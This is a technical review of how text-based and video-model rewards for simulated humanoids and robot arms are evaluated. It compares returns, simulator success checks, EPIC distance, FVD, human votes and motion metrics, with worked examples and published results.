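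One of Luo and colleagues' prompts is "a robot arm is closing the door of a black safe". A test of the door's position can show whether the door is closed. It doesn't measure whether the arm pushed the door gently or slammed it, whether it hit anything on the way, or what colour the safe is. These omissions matter little for this prompt, since most people who type it want a closed door. The test matches the prompt much more closely here than it does for walking.

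It is less clear when success should be checked. If the arm closes a drawer and then knocks it open again, the rollout succeeds under a rule that counts any moment but fails under a stricter rule that counts only the last one. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) uses the stricter rule because it is closer to what a real robot would need. Luo and colleagues define the success rate as the proportion of rollouts in which the agent completes the task, which fits either rule.

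### Whether returns are an unfair yardstick

Luo and colleagues call the return an "unfavorable" measure for their method. The ground-truth reward uses sensors to measure quantities such as speed and energy use, and applies thresholds that an agent trained on images and text can't know. The agent might therefore walk well by ordinary standards and still lose reward.

How much this matters depends on the task. The running target is 10 metres per second, close to the average speed of the 100-metre world record. A humanoid that jogged at 3 metres per second would satisfy "a person running" but score 0.3 for speed. The walking target is slower than most adults walk, so a humanoid with a normal human gait would reach it. For standing, the head and torso are visible in the frame, and only the effort is hidden. Luo and colleagues used returns for standing and walking, where the disadvantage is fairly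 small, but not for running, where it would have been severe.

The handicap can also only lower a score, so it is a reason to be cautious about low returns but not to discount high ones. It doesn't favour the CLIP reward over TADPoLe, because both rewards use only images and text. It does distort comparisons with the two agents whose rewards could use the sensors, one trained directly on the ground-truth reward and the other with Text2Reward, whose generated code can use speed and direction.

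The main reason to trust the standing reward as a metric is that the agent never received it during training, which Luo and colleagues present as a disadvantage. The agent therefore had no opportunity to exploit it. A high training reward is weaker evidence because an agent can raise it without doing what the prompt meant. If a policy had merely found pictures that confuse a diffusion model, there would be little reason for them to show a humanoid with a vertical torso and its head at standing height for 300 steps. A high standing return therefore makes it much more likely that the humanoid is standing.

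### How independent the metrics were

This argument requires that the method did not use the metric, and TADPoLe used it in several places. The weights in the denoising reward came from a search judged by standing and walking returns. Luo and colleagues also tried four window lengths for Video-TADPoLe and reported the best one for each task. Picking the best of several noisy results overstates how good it is. The walking returns had a standard deviation of 48 points between seeds. If all four windows were equally good and each result were an average over five seeds, the best of the four would exceed the true value by about 22 points on average. Tuning a handful of settings gives far less room to exploit the metric than training for two million steps does, but the walking return still partly measures how well the search went.

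On Meta-World, Luo and colleagues trained the agent partly on the same success check they later used to evaluate it. Following earlier work, they added a sparse success reward, scaled by 2, to the text-based reward. The agent received this extra reward only when the simulator registered the task as done.

The success rates still measure how well the text reward guides exploration. A sparse signal is of little use to an agent that never reaches the goal, so the text reward has to bring the arm close enough for the signal to appear. The success rates can't show that an agent trained on the text reward alone would close the door, or would stop once the door was closed. An agent trained on the sparse signal alone would be a useful control, because any reward that merely keeps the arm moving near the door might also help it find the goal.

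### From walking to kneeling

The point of measuring standing and walking, which can be checked, is to learn about prompts such as "a person kneeling", for which Luo and colleagues had no ground truth. The reasoning is that if the reward produced good walking, it will probably produce good kneeling too.

Using benchmark returns as a stand-in for intent has some merit, because the diffusion models are frozen, the weights are the same for every prompt, and nothing in the formula is specific to walking. If a method failed at standing, there would be little reason to trust it on kneeling.

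But the inference assumes that a reward's accuracy carries over from one prompt to another, and the benchmark can't test this. Prompts with a ground truth are not a random sample, because they have one only where someone could reduce the behaviour to a height and a speed, which is hard to do for the lotus position. They also describe everyday activities that must appear in many captions, so an image model has probably learned them better than the splits. The CLIP reward's uneven results across Rocamonde and colleagues' poses show that the assumption is risky.

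The walking agent learned from Video-TADPoLe and the kneeling agent from the single-frame version, so the walking return is evidence about a different model from the one that rewarded kneeling. Only the standing return comes from the same model and settings as kneeling.

Measuring more poses would be better than assuming that results on a few apply to the rest. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) picked 50 stable poses for a simulated humanoid and measured the distance between the body and each pose, so they didn't need a formula to define kneeling. Their model, FB-CPR, reached a kneeling pose in 90% of rollouts but a hands-and-knees pose in only 1%. It reached several standing poses every time but never reached any of the three sitting poses. Policies trained separately for each pose reached all of these, so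 they were all physically possible. The results concern one model's abilities, not the accuracy of a reward, but they show that a score on standing poses may be a poor guide to performance on floor poses.

The 1% also depends on the threshold, because FB-CPR was often near the pose without getting close enough to count. On a second measure, which averages closeness to the pose over the whole rollout, it scored 0.73 for hands and knees, compared with 0.95 for kneeling.

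### Lower returns but similar success

Tirinzoni and colleagues also asked people to judge the behaviour, so differences in return can be compared with those judgements. They wrote 45 reward functions for tasks such as moving at a given speed or raising one arm, and trained a separate policy from scratch for each with the algorithm TD3. FB-CPR is a single model that was not trained separately for each task. It learned in advance from its own practice and about 29 hours of recorded human movement, with a penalty for visiting states unlike those in the recordings. As in RLZero, a vector selects one policy from a large family, and FB-CPR computes that vector from the reward function.

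TD3 had a much higher average return on the benchmark than FB-CPR, 249.7 against 151.7. The team then showed 50 raters a video from each method for all 45 reward tasks and for the 50 poses. The raters did not know which method had produced which video, and the team randomised the videos' positions on the screen. For the reward tasks, raters read a plain description, such as "standing with left hand low (at hip height) and right hand high (above head)", and said whether the behaviour in each video achieved it.

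| | TD3 | FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, 45 reward tasks | 249.7 | 151.7 |
| Success on reward tasks, judged by people | Similar | Similar |
| More human-like, reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
| More human-like, 50 poses | 6% | 69% |

The remaining votes came from raters who answered that both videos looked human-like or that neither did. Raters who had read the description thus saw about equal success despite a gap of nearly 100 points in return. TD3 earned its extra return from things that the raters either didn't notice or didn't care about.

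The TD3 videos came from the run that scored best on the metric out of three seeds, so bad luck in training is an unlikely explanation. Selecting by the metric may even have favoured runs that exploited the reward. For the poses, the paper is inconsistent about which method had the higher success rate, so only its human-likeness figures are usable.

Tirinzoni and colleagues blame rewards that leave too much unsaid. They illustrate this with a reward for running that gives 1 whenever

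$$v_x^2+v_y^2>2$$

which means any horizontal speed above about 1.4 metres per second. A brisk walk satisfies it, and so would rolling along the ground. On vague rewards like this one, TD3 produced completely unnatural movement, while FB-CPR ran forwards, probably because most of the running in its recordings is forwards. The reward left a gap and the recordings filled it.

These results support Luo and colleagues' complaint about returns, because a policy can lose a good deal of return without looking any less successful. They also suggest that returns fail to credit naturalness, which the denoising reward is supposed to add. But FB-CPR learned naturalness from recordings of human motion, so these results don't show whether a diffusion model can supply it too. Human-likeness is not a substitute for success either, because raters sometimes called an FB-CPR video human-like even though they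 thought it had failed the task.

### When the simulator's check is wrong

Success checks look safer than returns because they test an outcome directly. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, examined the checks in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, over 65 short actions such as closing a drawer. Three of their examples show how a check can pass a failure:

| Instruction | What the check tested | What had happened |
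|---|---|---|
| Place the mug under the coffee dispenser | Mug near the dispenser, gripper away | The mug lay on its side |
| Lower the heat of the kettle | Knob within the low-heat range | The robot had turned the heat up, though still within that range |
| Close the blender lid securely | Lid touching the blender, gripper away | The lid did not cover the opening |

Each check tests a condition that every success meets but omits something the instruction plainly requires. The kettle is the most instructive case because the mistake cannot be detected from the final state alone. "Lower" describes a change, and the check did not measure the knob's earlier position.

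PROVE replaces the check with a vision-language model that sets the conditions for success before it sees the result. The model writes up to four conditions from the instruction, then revises them to fit the starting scene so that they don't, for instance, require the robot to close a door that was open at the start. An image generator then draws how the scene might look after a success, and the model uses the drawing to make the conditions about position and support more precise. Once the conditions are fixed, the model compares them with 18 images from the last second of the rollout.

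The model judges without seeing the drawing. When Lyu and colleagues included it, agreement with human labels fell from 96.8% to 90.4%. They suggest that a generated drawing shows only one of many acceptable outcomes, so a judge that compares the result with the drawing will reject the others.

Humans labelled 6,500 rollouts of one policy as successes or failures. The simulator's checks, which have direct access to its state, agreed with the human labels on 69.1% of the rollouts. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on 86.1%, using only the instruction and the final images. The checks passed 22% of the rollouts that humans labelled as failures and rejected 37% of those labelled as successes.

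Lyu and colleagues then applied both methods to four other robot policies, with 6,500 rollouts each.

| Policy | Success by the simulator's checks | Success by PROVE | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.8% (1st) | 46.3% (1st) | 2,956 |
| RLDX-1 | 70.0% (2nd) | 40.1% (4th) | 2,242 |
| PRTS | 66.1% (3rd) | 43.9% (2nd) | 2,637 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.1% (4th) | 41.1% (3rd) | 842 |

The checks gave success rates 12 to 40 points higher than PROVE did. Annotators watched all 8,677 rollouts on which the two disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and sided with PROVE in 95.42% of them. They did not review the rollouts on which the two agreed, so any shared mistakes remain in the figures.

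The new ranking's reversal of PRTS and RLDX-1 would hold up even if every disagreement the annotators decided against PROVE had favoured PRTS over RLDX-1, because PRTS would still have 2,745 successes to RLDX-1's 2,724. But RLDX-1 and GR00T N1.5 are only 66 successes apart under PROVE, so corrections of the same size could put them in either order.

The error in the success checks varies between policies, so researchers can't simply subtract it, and it can change how the policies rank. For the policy with human labels on every rollout, the checks gave a success rate of 46% and the human labels gave 58%, so the checks were 12 points too strict. For another policy, they were 40 points too generous by PROVE's estimate. For a third, tested on a set of 15 actions, the checks and PROVE nearly agreed, at 50.6% and 50.2%. The reliability of a success check therefore depends on which mistakes a policy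 tends to make, which the person who wrote the check could not have known.

Meta-World is probably less exposed to this problem than RoboCasa365. Its scenes are simpler, with one arm and one or two relevant objects, and there are fewer ways for a drawer to pass a position check without actually being closed. Lyu and colleagues tested only one simulator, so they give no error rate for Meta-World, but their method would be easy to apply there. People could watch samples of the rollouts that the simulator passed and failed, without knowing which were which.

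## Measures that test a reward without training a policy

Votes, model judges and task metrics need a trained policy, and training is slow. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid for 10 million steps per seed, with a CLIP model scoring the frames. A bad policy is also hard to interpret, because the reward may have been wrong or the learning algorithm may have failed to optimise a good one. Researchers therefore also test rewards directly, by comparing them with human labels, checking that a good clip scores higher than a bad one, or measuring how realistic the underlying model's videos look.

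### EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences that can't change the best policy. One such difference is scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. Another is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state a number. The agent gains a bonus on reaching a state and loses it on leaving, so over a long rollout the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state.

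EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward function $R$ into a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The distance then depends on the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms, which ignores scale:

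$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho\left(C(R_1),C(R_2)\right)}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Kneeling has no true reward function to compare with, so a co-author of Rocamonde and colleagues labelled frames as kneeling or not, and the label served as a reward of 1 or 0. The label and the CLIP reward both depend only on the state in the frame. In that case $m$ is the same for every state, so the three added terms reduce to a constant, $-\bar m$, and a constant doesn't affect a correlation. What remains is the plain correlation between the CLIP rewards and the labels. For labels of 0 and 1 it equals

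$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R_{\text{CLIP}})}}\;\left(\bar R_{\text{CLIP}}^{\,\text{goal}}-\bar R_{\text{CLIP}}^{\,\text{other}}\right)$$

where the bars mark the average CLIP reward over kneeling frames and over all other frames.

In an invented example with four frames, the two that show kneeling have CLIP rewards of 0.30 and 0.26, and the two that don't have 0.24 and 0.20. The averages are 0.28 and 0.22, a difference of 0.06. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the labels and 0.036 for the rewards, so $\rho=(0.5/0.036)\times0.06\approx0.83$ and the distance is $\sqrt{0.17/2}\approx0.29$.

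Whether 0.29 is good enough is hard to say. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return the agent loses by optimising the substitute reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$:

$$G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})\le\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $G_R$ is the expected return under $R$, and $\pi^*_R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ are the best policies for the two rewards. $K$ is at least 1 and is larger when the sample gives poorer coverage of the states these policies visit. In the example, $\|R\|_2$ is about 0.71. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value Rocamonde and colleagues used for the humanoid, the bound is about 66 even if $K=1$. An agent that knelt forever would earn only 20, so the bound doesn't rule out a policy that never kneels. Even with $K=1$, the distance would have to be below about 0.09 for the bound to fall below 20.

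The theorem also covers only optimal policies, which training seldom reaches. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define regret over all pairs of policies and show that, under that definition, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. The family of distances they propose gives both bounds, but it requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

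### A smooth curve and a sudden success

Rocamonde and colleagues computed the distance for the kneeling task with four CLIP models of increasing size. The distance fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but policies trained with the three smaller models had a success rate of 0%, against 100% for the largest.

The distance therefore ranked the best model first but did not indicate the model size at which success would begin. Someone who had tested only the three smaller models could have predicted the fourth model's distance fairly well from the trend, but would have had no reason to expect that model to produce a kneeling humanoid.

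One possible explanation is that the distance averages over many frames, whereas the policy depends on which behaviour gets the highest reward. Suppose crouching scores 0.27 with all four models, while kneeling scores 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.28 from the smallest model to the largest. Agreement with the labels improves a little at each step, but kneeling outscores crouching only with the largest model. Rocamonde and colleagues didn't report which poses the smaller models scored highest, so this remains a guess. The pass mark of half a rollout probably isn't the cause, because the raw labels also differ sharply between the two largest models.

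The shape of the reward matters too. In MountainCar, a simple benchmark in which a car has to climb a hill, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place with the original plain graphics, but it rose so unevenly that no agent learned the task. With realistic textures and the baseline correction, the reward sloped up towards the peak, and agents succeeded every time for most settings of the correction.

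The same correction lowered the distance for kneeling with all four CLIP models. However, it didn't improve the three humanoid poses that had not been fully learned, and strong settings made them worse. The team measured the distance only for kneeling, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but a lower distance on that prompt didn't predict better behaviour on the others.

### Which states the sample contains

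EPIC distance depends on which states are sampled. Gleave and colleagues showed this with Mirage, a reward they designed to make their own measure fail. In their task, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| States sampled from | Distance from Mirage to the true reward |
|---|---|
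| An agent acting at random | 0.017 |
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

An agent acting at random rarely reaches the distant spot, and an expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looked nearly perfect under both samples. Under random sampling it looked better than a learned reward whose distance was 0.036. Policies trained on that learned reward had an average return of −5.5, almost as good as the −5.2 from the true reward, while policies trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. The problem appeared only under the mixture, where the expert's actions took the point around the wall and the random ones then took it off course.

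The four-frame example shows how little a rare state affects the distance. If the set grows to 1,000 frames in the same proportions and then gains one frame of an odd crouch that isn't kneeling but has a CLIP reward of 0.34, the distance rises from 0.290 to 0.294. Yet 0.34 is the highest reward in the set, so an agent that can hold the crouch will do so for the whole rollout.

Rocamonde and colleagues took their labelled frames from the training run with the highest CLIP reward for the largest model, using every saved version of the policy. This was sensible for that model, because if its reward had favoured a wrong pose, the agent would probably have found the pose and the sample would have included it. But agents trained with the three smaller models may have settled into poses that the largest model's agent never tried. If so, the distances make the smaller models' rewards look better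 than they are.

### An expert clip against a poor one

A simpler test needs only two videos. In Adapt2Act, their 2025 study of adapted video models, Luo and colleagues call it policy discrimination. They used it to choose settings $h$ for the Video-TADPoLe reward such that

$$R_h(\text{expert clip},\text{prompt})>R_h(\text{poor clip},\text{prompt})$$

The search covered the noise level, the number of frames in each window, and the number of steps skipped between windows. Such a search takes far less time than training a policy for every combination of settings.

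The test is also easy to pass by chance. A reward that ordered the two clips at random would be right half the time, so if ten unrelated settings were tried, at least one would pass in 99.9% of searches. Real settings are related, so the true figure is lower, but adding clips would lower it much more. Luo and colleagues suggest including intermediate clips if there are any. With five clips of graded quality, a random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

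The test also requires an example of the wanted behaviour, which text rewards were supposed to make unnecessary. Testing the reward for "a person kneeling" would require a video of this humanoid kneeling well, made before any policy could kneel. Luo and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing the settings on one task and reusing them for new prompts in the same environment, which they report worked without problems. However, no test has shown that the reward scores good behaviour higher than bad for the new prompts.

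Even on a prompt with examples, the test may not predict what the policy learns. Luo and colleagues used policy discrimination to choose the settings for a small video model that they had trained only on recordings from the simulator. The model's rewards apparently distinguished good walking from bad on the chosen clips, but humanoids trained to walk with them averaged a ground-truth return of 2.4 over five seeds, compared with 145.8 for those trained with the large general-purpose model AnimateDiff.

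A policy in training passes through many states that appear in neither clip. Mirage would almost certainly have passed a comparison between an expert and a random agent, since it agrees with the true reward on nearly every state that either visits. A better set of clips would include near misses and detours, which needn't be hard to record. For another experiment, Luo and colleagues recorded an agent that took the expert's action 30% of the time and a random one otherwise, much like the mixture that exposed Mirage.

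### Fréchet Video Distance

Researchers who build video generators usually judge them by the quality of their videos, and it is natural to hope that a better generator is also a better reward. The usual measure is Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced. It passes a set of real videos and a set of generated ones through I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, and turns each video into a vector. It then summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and computes

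$$\text{FVD}=\|\mu_R-\mu_G\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $R$ for real and $G$ for generated. Lower is better. Small samples inflate the result, so even two sets of real videos from the same source score above zero, and comparisons are fair only between sets of equal size. Unterthiner and colleagues found that FVD agreed well with people's judgements of generated videos.

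Later work found that FVD neglects motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) made two distorted versions of real videos, warping every frame identically in one and differently in the other. Individual frames were equally damaged in both versions, but the second also flickered. Over six datasets, the flicker raised FVD by only 4% to 36%. They also generated videos with no motion and showed that carefully selecting among them could lower FVD sharply.

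The cause lies mostly in the features. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from different directions in feature space. Directions linked to flicker contributed less than those linked to appearance with I3D, but more with the newer network VideoMAE-v2. This weakness matters for prompts such as "a dog walking", where a motionless dog is a known failure.

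### Similar video quality, different rewards

Luo and colleagues measured both FVD and usefulness as a reward for the same models, which allows a direct comparison. They adapted AnimateDiff to Meta-World's robot arm using 25 expert videos from each of seven tasks, or in one case only still images. Three of their methods matter most here:

- Direct finetuning continues training the part of AnimateDiff that handles motion on the robot videos.
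- Subject customization teaches the model what the arm looks like from a few still images, without any motion.
- Inverse probabilistic adaptation leaves AnimateDiff unchanged, trains a small second model on the robot videos, and adds a share of its noise prediction to AnimateDiff's.

Plain probabilistic adaptation combines the same two models but uses the small one as the main model. For each version, Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 videos and computed FVD, separately for tasks in the adaptation data (seen) and tasks outside it (unseen). They then used each version as the reward for training policies on nine tasks, seven of them unseen, with three seeds per task.

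| Model | FVD, seen tasks | FVD, unseen tasks | Success of trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, unadapted | 4,625 | 4,470 | 39.8% |
| Small model alone | 2,987 | 3,081 | 30.2% |
| Direct finetuning | 946 | 915 | 31.0% |
| Subject customization | 2,213 | 2,316 | 44.0% |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 848 | 1,238 | 40.2% |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 929 | 1,250 | 68.3% |

Direct finetuning and inverse probabilistic adaptation have almost the same FVD on seen tasks, and direct finetuning has a much better FVD on unseen ones. Yet as a reward, direct finetuning produced less than half as many successes as inverse probabilistic adaptation. It also did worse than subject customization, which has more than twice the FVD of either method on seen tasks, and worse than the unadapted model, which has by far the worst FVD.

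Success varied a great deal between seeds, so small differences, such as 44.0% against 39.8%, mean little. The gap between 31.0% and 68.3% is too large to dismiss as seed variation. Inverse probabilistic adaptation also did best when Luo and colleagues replaced AnimateDiff with another video model, at 65.2% against 37.5% for that model without adaptation.

Across the six models in the table, the rank correlation between low FVD and high success is 0.49 on seen tasks and 0.14 on unseen ones. With so few models, either value could easily arise by chance.

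FVD is likely to be only weakly related to how well a model works as a reward. It measures how well the model generates videos from scratch, whereas a denoising reward uses the model only to assess frames that the simulator has already rendered. FVD also ignores whether each video fits its prompt. If a model drew a closing window for drawer prompts and a closing drawer for window prompts, the pooled videos could look just as realistic, but its denoising reward would send the arm to the wrong object.

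Luo and colleagues also tried a version of FVD closer to how the reward uses the model. They added heavy noise to real frames from the simulator, had each model denoise them with the prompt, and computed FVD on the results. On seen tasks, probabilistic adaptation and its inverse scored 623 and 627, which they connect with the inverse method's success as a reward. But the best score, 603, came from the small model alone, which had the lowest success rate. Over the six models, the rank correlation is slightly negative, at −0.26. A model can restore a familiar scene accurately even when the prompt has little effect on the result.

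Studies that use video models for planning report a similar gap. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025), agents chose actions by generating videos of the likely outcomes, and how well the model followed the proposed actions mattered more than visual quality. According to *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 have the best visual quality but make severe errors in physical dynamics. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, also questions the assumption that a lower FVD means a better simulator. None of these studies used the models as rewards, so Adapt2Act is more direct evidence.

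### States that only optimisation finds

All of these tests score images chosen in advance, whereas during training the reward influences which images appear, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. Skalse and colleagues point out that accuracy on a test set holds only for the states in that set, and that optimising the reward necessarily moves the policy to other states. The policy will tend to move to states that the reward overrates, however rare they were in the sample. FVD tests for this even less directly, because it includes no frames from the agent.

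How much this matters depends on how far training moves the policy from the behaviour in the test data. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out robot episodes and the success of policies trained with it, and concluded that offline accuracy is a useful guide. Their policies had learned the tasks from demonstrations before they were trained with the reward, so they probably stayed close to the behaviour in the held-out episodes. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robot policies that follow written instructions. Its reward models were poor at recognising success in one of four groups of tasks, and training improved the policies least in that group.

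Research on language models also suggests that the test has to resemble the training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy may be misleading when it is measured on outputs that differ from those the policy produces in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted which reward model would train the best policy much better than accuracy on a general benchmark did.

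Gleave and colleagues observed both outcomes with the same rewards, using a method that learns a reward and a policy together from expert behaviour. The policies learned alongside the two rewards did well, with average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards averaged −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were reasonable along the path the first policies had taken and wrong elsewhere. The humanoids in the VLM-RM and TADPoLe studies also started from scratch, so a good offline score is less reassuring for them than for a robot arm that begins with demonstrations.

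A test set can include such states only if someone optimises the reward first. Rocamonde and colleagues had already trained policies for the three smaller CLIP models, so labelling frames from those runs and recomputing the distance would show whether the original sample had missed the poses these models scored highest. For a new reward, a short training run could supply frames showing the wrong poses that are easy to reach, though perhaps not those that an agent reaches only after millions of steps.

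## How well votes, model judges and task scores agree

A model judge or a task metric can replace a panel of people only if it usually agrees with them. It can agree at either of two levels without agreeing at the other. Sample-level agreement means that the individual rollouts people rate highly also get high scores from the judge or metric. System-level agreement means that the methods people rate highly on average also get high average scores.

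In the invented example below, three methods each produce five rollouts, and people and a metric each accept or reject every one.

| Method | Rollouts people accept | Rollouts the metric accepts | Success rate, by either count | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 4 of 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 40% | 4 of 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 20% | 2 of 5 |

The metric gives the correct success rate for every system, so its system-level correlation with people's judgments is 1. But it is wrong about 10 of the 15 individual rollouts, and the correlation across them is −0.39. Only one of the six rollouts it accepts is a success, and a random choice of six would usually contain more.

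Real metrics are rarely this perverse, but averaging can make a weak one look much better. Suppose that quality varies between methods with variance $V$, and that people's rating and the metric's score for a rollout each add an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. If a study averages $n$ rollouts per method, the correlation between the two is roughly

$$\rho_n=\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2/n}$$

With $\sigma^2=9V$, the correlation is 0.10 for single rollouts and 0.92 for averages of 100. The user study by Luo and colleagues used one video per method and prompt, so $n=1$ and the single-rollout and average correlations are the same.

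Averaging removes only errors that vary from rollout to rollout, so more rollouts won't correct a metric that overrates everything one method produces. The success checks that Lyu and colleagues examined had this fault, overrating some robot policies and underrating another.

### Votes and returns for the same walking policies

The two walking prompts are the only ones for which Luo and colleagues published both a return and a vote.

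| Reward used in training | Humanoid return | Majority accepted the humanoid | Dog return | Majority accepted the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 275.1 | Yes | 280.1 | Yes |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.6 | Yes | 60.2 | Yes |
| ViCLIP | 25.5 | Yes | 14.7 | No |
| Text2Reward | 3.4 | No | 63.2 | No |
| LIV | 0.7 | No | 16.9 | No |

Votes and returns put the policies for each prompt in nearly the same order. Comparing policies within each prompt gives 12 pairs in total where voters accepted one policy and rejected the other, and the accepted policy has the higher return in 11. In the exception, the rejected Text2Reward dog has a return 3 points above that of the accepted Video-TADPoLe dog, a gap well within the variation between seeds. But no single return marks where a policy starts to look like walking, since voters accepted a humanoid with a return of 25.5 and rejected a dog with 63.2.

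Both of those dogs earned about a fifth of the possible 300 points, but policies can reach that score in different ways. Video-TADPoLe's dog appeared to take steps, which voters could see. Luo and colleagues don't describe the dog trained with Text2Reward. Text2Reward's reward code could use the simulator's sensor data, so training may have improved some quantities in the ground-truth reward without producing a gait that people would recognise.

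The two humanoids did about equally well in the vote, although their returns differed by 120 points. The return falls when the body moves too slowly or leans, whereas voters only had to say whether the video matched "a person walking" well enough, and a lopsided sideways walk apparently did. Participants could still see the difference, since 21 of 25 chose Video-TADPoLe's humanoid as the more natural. Tirinzoni and colleagues' raters likewise saw about equal success despite a large gap in return.

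The vote and the return may also be based on different behaviour. The ViCLIP humanoid's return of 25.5 is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 40.5. Returns can't be negative, so at least one run must have reached about 77, and the other four can have averaged no more than 13. Voters saw a single video. If it came from the best run, they were judging a much better walker than the average suggests, which would explain much of the conflict.

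### Motion metrics against 1,400 human ratings

Ten policies are too few to show how well a metric agrees with human judgement in general. The most direct test comes from text-to-motion generation, in which a model turns a sentence into a moving skeleton without a simulator or a reward. In *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 1,400 motions. Each of the 280 prompts had five motions, one from each of four models and one recorded from a person. Three online raters scored every motion from 0 to 4 for naturalness and for faithfulness to the prompt, which this report calls text alignment.

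They compared these ratings with several kinds of metric:

- Coordinate errors measure how far a motion departs from a recorded motion for the same prompt, either in position (average error) or in how much each joint moves (variance error). The root joint carries the body's path through space.
- R-Precision uses an encoder that places motions and texts in one space, and checks whether the right prompt is among the closest in a batch of 32.
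- Multimodal Distance is the distance between a motion and its prompt in that space, so it resembles a contrastive reward.
- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated and real motions as whole sets, as FVD does for videos.
- MoBERT, their own metric, reads the text and the motion in one network and estimates whether they belong together. A second version adds a small model fitted to the human ratings.

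The table gives correlations with the ratings, with signs arranged so that a positive number means agreement.

| Metric | Alignment, single motions | Naturalness, single motions | Alignment, system averages | Naturalness, system averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance error, root joint | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Average error, root joint | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average error, other joints | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
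| R-Precision | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Multimodal Distance | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| FID | not defined | not defined | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| MoBERT, without ratings | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| MoBERT, fitted to ratings | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

None of the metrics then in use correlated even moderately with human ratings of single motions. Noisy ratings can't be the main reason. The raters' agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.70 for alignment and 0.65 for naturalness. With three such ratings averaged, a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.9. R-Precision is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it can only be 0 or 1 for a single motion.

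The coordinate errors show that a metric can rank systems well but fail on single motions, and vice versa. The root joint's variance error is useless for single motions but ranks the systems well. The average error of the other joints is the best of the older metrics on single motions but among the worst on systems. If this metric's mistakes were pure noise, averaging 280 motions per system should have raised its correlation from 0.21 to about 0.99. The correlation instead fell to 0.12, so the metric must consistently score some systems too high or too low.

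The system-level figures are very uncertain because they are based on only five systems. The 95% confidence interval for R-Precision's 0.82 runs from −0.24 to 0.99. Voas and colleagues also chose the R-Precision setting that agreed best with the ratings, and they warn that chance could affect results from so few systems.

Naturalness and alignment ratings correlated at 0.63 for single motions (a table in the paper has 0.62) and at 0.83 for system averages. A correlation of 0.63 means the two ratings share about 40% of their variance, so a high naturalness rating is weak evidence that a particular motion fits its prompt. Part of the overlap may exist because the same person gave both ratings for the same video. The wording of a scale can also add to the overlap. In *MixiMotion* (2026), the middle mark for naturalness describes a motion that is synthetic but "recognizable as the intended action",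 which makes the naturalness score depend partly on the prompt.

### What later studies changed

*Progressive Human Motion Generation Based on Text and Few Motion Frames* (2025) recomputed two of the metrics with its own encoder and compared them with the same ratings. R-Precision's system-level correlation with alignment rose from 0.82 to 0.96. FID's rose from 0.71 to 0.99 for alignment and from 0.27 to 0.80 for naturalness. A correlation reported for FID therefore applies only to FID computed with that particular encoder. With only five systems, an encoder could also easily produce a high correlation by chance.

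The favourable result for R-Precision did not hold for stronger systems. In *DiMo* (2026), people saw a prompt with two or three motions and picked the motion that best fitted the prompt. The table combines their choices with the automatic scores.

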